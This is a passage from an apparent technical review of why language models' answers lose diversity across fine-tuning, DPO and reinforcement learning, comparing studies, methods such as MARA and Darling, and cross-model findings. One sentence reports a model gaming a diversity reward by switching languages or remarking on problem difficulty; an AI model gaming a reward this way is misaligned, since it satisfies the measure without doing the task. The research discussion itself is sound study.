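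The two explanations are compatible, because the optimum depends on both the reward and β. Suppose annotators consider A, B and C equally good but add a small bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. The optimum is then proportional to p^(1 + α/β). If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split is again 78/20/2. If β is 0.02, the exponent is 6, and the model gives A 98.5% of the time, B 1.5% and C about 0.002%. A preference for familiarity that does no harm in any single comparison can therefore have a large effect when the penalty is weak, and the rarest answer loses the largest fraction of its probability. The example assumes that familiar text means a popular position, which may not be true. Annotators may just as easily prefer a conventional argument for B to an unusual one for A.

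Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, a prompting method that needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The model might give the first joke a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25, and a program then picks one of the five at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking for a single joke tends to produce the same one each time, but even the most predictable reply to a request for five gives the program five jokes to choose from.

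Asking a model to state probabilities may add little to asking it for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking a model for all the answers it can think of, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers and the instructions in the user's prompt, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the correct answers with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with the plain request. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. When the instructions were in the system prompt, both models covered more with verbalized sampling. These questions have checkable answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model's stated probabilities for A, B and C would resemble any real population's.

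### Raising the reward for rare answers

Developers can change the optimum by changing the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer with the highest probability under the starting model. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the anchor was under that model. This bonus exactly cancels the starting model's differences in probability between good answers, so they are all equally probable at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

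*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Darling, a method that needs no starting probabilities. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a trained classifier judges which mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

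Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in the group, with a lower limit on the frequency so that a very rare answer doesn't get an enormous reward. In theory, this makes each answer's final share proportional to its reward.

Suppose a model writes ten equally good answers on compulsory voting: six for A, three for B and one for C. Each answer would receive the following reward.

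| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Darling | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Division by frequency | 1.67 | 3.33 | 10 |

Like max-min training, all three corrections push the model towards giving each position a third of the time. Sinha and colleagues' method could in principle produce a 60/30/10 split if a developer set the rewards at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their experiments don't test anything like this.

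Darling and division by frequency also require somebody to decide what counts as a different answer, and splitting C into two versions would again increase its total share. MARA avoids this decision by treating every text separately, but if there are ten times as many good arguments for A as for C, making every text equally likely still gives A ten times C's share.

Darling and division by frequency are also limited because they can only reward answers that appear in the sampled group. Darling's experiments used eight answers per prompt, and a group of eight from the imaginary country has no C answer 43% of the time. If earlier training had reduced C to 0.1% of answers, it would be missing from 99% of groups and almost never earn its bonus.

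Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, comparing Darling with GRPO, a standard algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with GRPO but rose to 5.49 with Darling. Darling's answers also won 55% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, while GRPO's won 49%. When asked for a single shop to check first for a leather wallet, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times before training with Darling. Afterwards, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

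The effect of rewarding diversity depends on how it is measured. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, a model working on mathematics problems often earned the diversity bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

MARA's gains in conversation were smaller than on the task of choosing 1 or 2, where many of its runs learned to produce both numbers almost equally often. On an open-ended chat test, training a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters using an ordinary algorithm reduced its number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.88. Training with MARA raised the number to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, but embedding diversity still fell from 0.220 to 0.186 or 0.193.

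Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles where several hypotheses fit the same data and a program can list them all. The trained models found the following shares of the valid hypotheses.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with division by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 10% | 61% |

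With only four answers per group, the result for cause-and-effect diagrams was 18%, hardly better than ordinary GRPO, because so few samples give a poor estimate of frequency. The method also found more high-scoring molecules in a drug-design task.

HypoSpace tests only checkable answers. The Darling and MARA experiments are more relevant to everyday use because they included conversation and creative requests, but none of the three methods' experiments measured political or moral positions. Varied answers about wallet shops are weak evidence that a model will keep a minority view on voting, especially if the reward model scores that view lower.

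### Rewarding a set of answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask the model for K different answers in a single response. They give one point for each answer on a list of accepted answers, plus a reward for avoiding repetition. With K = 3 and all three voting positions on the list, a response that names only A earns 1 point and one that names A, B and C earns 3. Reward optimisation can then concentrate on a single response without removing the minority positions, because the highest-scoring response contains them.

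Researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to give a set of answers on three kinds of task, and compared it with a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the set-trained model scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for the single-answer model, and used 43% fewer tokens. When each model gave 30 diagnoses per case, the set-trained model produced about eight distinct ones and the single-answer model about four. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses, without retraining it, raised its score only to 0.67.

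The gain came with a less accurate first diagnosis, which was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. This could matter to a patient whose doctor reads only the first line. On programming problems, by contrast, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. On trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%, although the set was more likely to include the right answer.

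In a second version, the model also gives its confidence in each answer, and the average squared error of those confidences is deducted from its reward. The error is (confidence − 1)² for a correct answer and confidence² for a wrong one, so a model that always wrote 100% would lose points whenever it was wrong. The penalty made the confidences more accurate on medical and programming tasks. On the trivia questions, the model tended to make its confidences add up to 1, even though most of its sets of answers didn't include the right one.

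Puri and colleagues used only tasks where a program could check the answers. To apply their reward to compulsory voting, a developer would have to list the accepted positions, and a model would get no reward for mentioning C if the developer left it out.

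## Where in training the diversity is lost

In theory, fine-tuning on representative answers preserves a 60/30/10 split on compulsory voting, while reward optimisation can make the answers nearly unanimous. But developers rarely fine-tune on representative answers, so we can't tell from theory alone which stage removes the most variety from a real model. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing versions of the same model saved after each stage.

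### Early evidence about RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF, in both wording and embeddings. GPT-4 also rated the RLHF summaries higher, even for news articles, which were not in the training data.

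RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. This did not happen when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. The similarity must therefore come at least partly from how RLHF optimises for the reward model's preferences.

The effect did not appear on every measure or task. The two versions were about equally varied when measured with a classifier that looks for contradictions. On general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. Real training runs evidently don't always end near the optimum that the formula describes.

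Kirk and colleagues did not include a base model in their diversity comparison, so they could not tell how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured every step of a controlled training process, distinguishing variety in the next token from variety in whole answers. It reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently, so the stage that looks most harmful may depend on which one is measured.

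### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. All of them come from one base model, by three routes:

- **Think** reasons before answering. Its fine-tuning answers came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same stages, but its fine-tuning answers came from more sources, including several GPT models.
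- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the gap between Think's 62% loss of diversity and Instruct's 38% loss to the breadth of the fine-tuning data, and advise developers who value variety to draw answers from several models with different training. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned model rather than the base model, so Instruct regained diversity that Think had already lost. This shows that broader data can restore some variety, but not how much a model would lose if it trained only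 on the broader data. Instruct's dataset also leaves out the written reasoning in Think's and adds examples of calling software functions.

Reasoning before answering could itself make Think's answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made Think answer without reasoning. They conclude that this recovers no diversity, and their figures support that conclusion on most tasks, but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the diversity score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The added variety may not be useful, because skipping the reasoning also made summaries much worse.

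Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same diversity. DPO removed far more from Instruct, which had more diversity before that stage. The breadth of the data seems to have affected when diversity was lost more than how much remained.

RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning, probably kept its variety partly because training changed it so little. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in a test called GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When a judge compared each model's stories with the base model's, it preferred RL-Zero's about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero is therefore weak evidence for skipping fine-tuning or for believing that reward optimisation is harmless. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

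The results for PRISM, the collection of conversations that includes contested topics, matter most for pluralism.

| Embedding diversity on PRISM | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| After DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.091 | 0.090 |

Both routes lost 78% of the diversity. Fine-tuning on broader data recovered only 13% of what Think's fine-tuning had removed (0.041 out of 0.308), compared with a median recovery of 40% across all tasks. DPO then erased this gain. Instruct's final answers also agreed with each other more often than they contradicted each other, unlike Think's. This suggests that Instruct lost variety in claims as well as in wording. But Karouzos and colleagues did not sort answers by position, and they say they can't determine which perspectives disappeared.

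### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. For six tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If training reduced diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct ones, for example, the fall among correct answers (0.12) would be 60% of the total fall (0.20). The researchers would attribute the other 40% to the removal of errors.

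| Task | Share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The results differ so much between the two sets of Python problems that none of these figures can be assumed to hold for a question about compulsory voting. The method doesn't work for PRISM because no program can check its answers.

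Narrowing among correct answers makes voting less useful, even in mathematics. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but the same pattern appears between models of equal accuracy. Two versions each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was too often the misconception. This follows from Condorcet's argument when judges are more likely to be wrong than right.

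### Inserting one reference answer

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the uniformity begins before any of these stages. The researchers first gave 100 open-ended prompts to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, and drew 50 answers to each prompt after every stage from fine-tuning onwards. The answers were already very alike after fine-tuning, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning raised this only modestly, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers at every stage. Fine-tuning had either created the uniformity or exposed preferences that the base model already had.

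Their next experiment is the closest existing test of what a single reference answer does. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format, "[topic] is a [image]", but none were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). When the researchers asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the model favoured one image for every topic, such as a river for time, except hope, where its choices varied more.

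They then trained new copies with one extra metaphor for each topic, attached to the same prompt they would use in the test.

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of the model's metaphors afterwards |
|---|---|
| The most common image before | 48–92% |
| The sixth most common image before | 1–12% |
| A food image that never appeared before | Not learned |

After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because the model did learn to compare time to food when the training data contained five to seven copies of the metaphor, less than 1% of the dataset. In a much larger dataset, one contractor or language model that repeats itself could easily supply seven similar answers.

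The simple update rule for fine-tuning, in which each step raises the reference's score by 1 minus its probability, produces the same pattern. Suppose one image starts at 30%, another starts at 1%, and many others each have a small share of the rest. With a step size of 1, one step on the common image raises it from 30% to about 46%. One step on the rare image raises it from 1% to less than 3%, although its score goes up by more. After five steps on the rare image, it also reaches about 46%. So a low starting probability slows a reference's rise but does not prevent it.

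If a base model seldom argues for position C on compulsory voting, one reference for C might hardly affect its answers, while one for A could make A dominant. A developer who wanted C in 10% of answers might need several references for it. Metaphors are only a rough guide to how positions behave, because choosing an image requires one or two words and arguing for a position requires a consistent essay. The experiment also covers only five topics and one base model.

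### Uniform answers from base models

Fortier and colleagues also looked for favourites in base models without training them, using three prompts. The first began a metaphor for the model to finish. The second put three well-known metaphors, such as "Life is a journey with no final destination", before the unfinished metaphor. The third opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot might.

Base models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families gave their most uniform metaphors after the chatbot opening and more varied ones with the plain prompt. After the chatbot opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Answers on other topics were less uniform. Qwen's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16% of its answers.

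A few words can therefore make an untrained model's answers much more uniform. But the example metaphors were clichés, so they may have encouraged more clichés. With examples about nature instead, the model moved towards images such as mist and seeds.

The most common metaphors also changed during training. The Llama base model most often compared language to a bridge, while the copy trained on the food metaphors most often compared it to a map. For nostalgia, the most common metaphor changed from a time machine to a photograph. Pretraining may make some narrow set of answers likely without determining which becomes most common. For moral and political questions, which answer becomes most common matters more than the narrowing.

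### Base models compared with finished models

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity to alignment, a general name for the training that follows pretraining. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. A question counted as collapsed if all ten answers fell into one group.

| Model | Collapsed questions | Average number of groups |
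|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, finished | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after all stages (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Qwen comparison is strong evidence that something after pretraining made the answers more alike. It doesn't show which stage did so, because Qwen's developers have not published the versions in between. Liu uses the Mistral models to attribute the change to DPO in particular, but that conclusion depends on an increase from three collapsed questions to eight. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 during fine-tuning and by about the same amount during DPO. In Tülu 3, it fell during fine-tuning and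 then mostly recovered.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is tested. On all 790 questions, 40% collapsed when Liu grouped answers by characters and 79% when an embedding model grouped them. In a test with 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 tokens to 200 cut the rate from 32% to 8%, but Liu also reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions. Some figures are hard to explain, such as the rise in the reported rate from 28% at a similarity threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5, since a stricter threshold should leave fewer collapsed questions. The comparison between the base and finished versions of Qwen is more reliable than either percentage alone, because Liu treated both versions alike.

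TruthfulQA is also a poor test of legitimate diversity. In one of Liu's examples, all ten answers explained that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and a model should give that answer every time. Liu is mainly concerned with methods that detect uncertainty by checking whether repeated answers disagree. These methods fail when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

### Why the studies disagree

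The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Fortier and colleagues and Liu both found that base models gave varied answers under ordinary prompting. Fortier and colleagues then showed that the same models could give uniform answers when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Neither study rules out the other's explanation. Most plausibly, pretraining makes certain answers easy to settle on, and later training makes the model settle on them by default.

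Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies measured similarity. Both tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues found that its answers to open-ended prompts read like paraphrases, whereas Liu found about nine groups among ten answers to factual questions. The studies used different prompts, but they also defined similarity differently. Two paraphrases can have nearly the same embedding and still share too few character pairs for Liu's method to group them. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that the range of answers narrows after fine-tuning across several models and benchmarks, so the small losses Liu measured at that stage may not be typical.

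Sampling settings also affect diversity. *Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, and values below 1 make answers more uniform. Suppose a model chooses between positions A, B and C with a single token, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.6 effectively raises each probability to the power 1/0.6, which changes the split to 73/23/4 without any change in the model. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, while the other stage comparisons used 1. Each study treated its own models alike, so its comparisons between them are fair, but absolute scores from different studies aren't comparable.

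| Study | Prompts | Where variety fell |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | RLHF, compared with fine-tuning |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks | Mostly fine-tuning in Think, fine-tuning and DPO in Instruct |
| Fortier and colleagues | Open-ended requests | By the end of fine-tuning, with signs in base models |
| Liu | Factual questions | Fine-tuning and DPO in Zephyr, hardly at all in Tülu 3 |

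The evidence also comes from few models. Two of the studies traced Olmo 3 and two traced Tülu 3, which started from Llama 3.1. Researchers often study these models because their developers publish the intermediate versions. Commercial chatbots may lose variety at other stages.

### What broader references could change

A single reference answer may have little effect, but many that take the same side can change a model's default position. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable options, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with one target answer per question, always from the same side of a value conflict. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all the questions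 they had not seen. This held for questions about work and family, which the training data left out, and even when a model's answers had favored the other side before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new default stance, contrary to what Fortier and colleagues concluded from metaphors. However, Fortier and colleagues added only one metaphor per topic to about 980 other examples, while Dierking and colleagues made every reference agree. The questions Dierking and colleagues used also listed both actions, so the model only had to switch between them rather than produce an unlikely answer. But the trained stance also spread to answers that the models wrote in their own words. With more training, the models became worse at following instructions to take the opposing side.

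Dierking and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on references from both sides of the same conflict. The nearest evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which measures the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Two random citizens of the imaginary country hold the same position 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while two answers from a model that answers 90/8/2 match 82% of the time. Some models varied too little and others too much, but in every experiment, more fine-tuning data from the target population moved the models' diversity towards the population's level. This is good evidence that broader references can work if there are enough of them. Like entropy, though, the probability of a match ignores which position has which share.

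Later training can also undo the gain. On PRISM, Instruct's broader fine-tuning data recovered a little diversity and DPO then removed it, so changing only the references would have achieved almost nothing by the end. Liu's results suggest that this loss can be avoided. Zephyr and Tülu 3 both used DPO with a KL penalty of 0.1. Zephyr's preference data came from one dataset, and its answers became less varied. Tülu 3's preference data covered several fields and included a correction for answer length, and its answers to factual questions became slightly more varied. Other differences between the two models could explain this, including Tülu 3's extra stage of reinforcement learning. Still, a developer who broadens the reference answers has reason to broaden the preference data as well.

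## How alike the answers of different models are

People who dislike one chatbot's stock answer can ask another, but this helps only if the second gives a different answer. If one company's model always argued for compulsory voting and another's always argued against it, neither model's position would vary, but people could still find both positions. Researchers have therefore compared models from different developers, using similarity scores, one-word answers and counts of factual claims.

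### The Artificial Hivemind

In the best-known comparison, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, so switching models often produced little more variety than asking the same model again.

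These scores mean little without a comparison. The original version of the paper compared them with the scores for pairs of answers to different prompts, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues propose a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The researchers took answers from 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and grouped them by idea in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read and grouped a sample of the answers to 15 prompts.

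| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. If we take one pair of answers that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher score only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

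Some of the original effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues say that pairs answering the same prompt exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But that ratio relies on a 61.2% figure from Jiang and colleagues' test of a special sampling method. The abstract of Schaeffer and colleagues' critique gives a lower figure for all same-prompt pairs, 28% to 44%, which makes the ratio about 1.4. Same-prompt pairs include some with different ideas, so neither ratio directly measures how often models give the same idea.

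Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to a prompt from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, each would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent from a random 50, so about 22 of the 25 would appear. This is a rough guide, since the most similar answers are not a random draw, but eight is closer to the one model expected if answers were distinct than to the 22 expected if models were indistinguishable.

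### Metaphors for time

The study's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". According to the original paper, the answers of 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 commercial models, and Claude listed the images in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and only 3.9% a weaver. The older answers from Jiang and colleagues' 43 models also had one dominant image and many rare ones rather than two clusters, with a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

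Even after this correction, the answers vary little. The effective number of images among the single-metaphor answers is 1.86, and two of these answers picked at random have a nearly three-in-four chance of sharing an image. But answers about time are unusually uniform. When Claude sorted answers on twelve topics by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only roughly 23% of those about nature or beauty.

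Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a week after the critique appeared. The text now refers to "two primary visual clusters", which limits the claim to how the points look on a plot. The revised abstract still describes a "pronounced" hivemind effect. The human data it lists are ratings of models' answers, not answers written by people.

Without human answers to these prompts, nobody can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Many people might also compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

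### Asking for more variety

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p, a way of sampling words meant to increase variety. Most pairs of answers remained very similar, and they concluded that solutions were needed "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the human evaluations by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is little evidence about whether other methods that don't change training would work.

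The most effective of five reworded prompts told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. With that prompt, average similarity across all 15 models and twelve topics fell from 0.66 to 0.56. The most common idea's share of the answers that Claude could classify fell from 48% to 34%.

However, the share that Claude could not classify roughly doubled from 20%, and the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not test whether the answers were still good. The different models' answers also changed in largely the same way. By one measure, their typical answers were no further apart than before, and by two others the increase was modest. A clever prompt can make each model less repetitive without making the models' typical answers differ much more from one another.

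### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by asking for answers that a program can match exactly. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each prompt eight times. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

Models that avoided the most common answer usually gave the second most common. Edison was the most common inventor named, and 95% of the other answers were Tesla. Asking for something unusual mostly changed which answers were common. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

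Parikh measures how conventional each model is by the average *surprisal* of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the share of all other models' answers that match it. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth has 3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, averaging 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, averaging 5.30.

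A model can score high because it prefers unusual answers or because it samples widely at random. WizardLM-2 averaged 3.04 bits in the main test but 0.94 when Parikh set the temperature to 0, which made it give its most probable answer. Its preferences were therefore as ordinary as any other model's. Parikh could not do this check for 47 of the models because the services that run them ignored the temperature setting. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

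Unlike the hivemind study, the census compares models with people. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first answer each person gave.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer (20 categories) | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, one per model or person (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

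The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was occupations, where the top shares were almost equal. The other was countries, because 66% of the people named their own, the United States, and the models almost never did.

The two groups did slightly different tasks. The people listed as many examples as they could, and the comparison uses only each person's first. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, but a broader sample would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

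When each model had one vote, the models' favourite answer matched the people's in only 5 of 14 categories. So the models did not simply exaggerate the most common choice among these people. If the same happened with opinions, the position that crowded out the others might not be the one most people hold.

### When the common answer appears in training

Parikh also tested models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

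| Model | Base | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Fine-tuning is the largest step in all three, but part of that step is learning to answer a question instead of continuing a text. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities that base models assign to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, while chance would give about 17%. For the largest Olmo model, fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but raised the top answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a uniformity that pretraining already created.

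The answer "serendipity" fits that view less well. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose it 46% of the time. The base version of the largest Olmo model never chose it in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning, it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

The frequency of "serendipity" doesn't explain this, since the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. But some of those examples demonstrate the use of software tools, including an artificial random-word generator that returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. A few repeated reference answers may have been enough to create a favourite, as they were in Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment. Parikh found only a correlation, though, and did not retrain the model without those examples. The two smaller models never chose the word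 at any stage.

Fortier and colleagues also suggest that changes after pretraining may not be enough to prevent uniformity. But results from two DeepSeek models that share a base give some reason for optimism. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which had further training, did so in only 7. Much of that difference came from wider sampling, since at a temperature of 0 the gap between their surprisal scores shrank from 1.6 bits to about 0.6.

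### Factual claims and web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much information a person can get from a model. They tested 27 models with 200 prompt templates on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the fall of the Berlin Wall. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that implied each other, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 Google results for each topic.

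Search was more diverse than every model, with an effective number of 3,110 compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, incorrectly says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information, when the correct figure is 15.7%. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, partly because 40 pages are a small sample of the web.

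The gap has narrowed over time, with diversity rising over three years in every model family except Qwen, and most sharply in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. But Parikh found no general trend across releases after accounting for model size, and GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. These findings are compatible because a newer model can mention more facts in a long answer and still answer "oak" every time it is asked to name a tree.

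Letting models read web pages before answering also increased the range of claims, from an estimated 940 to about 1,600. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if language models come to write most of those pages.

Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so make fewer different claims. The extra variety in small models could also come from mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

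A higher total can still leave out less prominent perspectives. Wright and colleagues matched the models' English claims about country-specific topics to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models represented the English articles significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. A reader could therefore get a wide range of claims about an event and still miss how people in that country describe it.

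### Why separate models might agree

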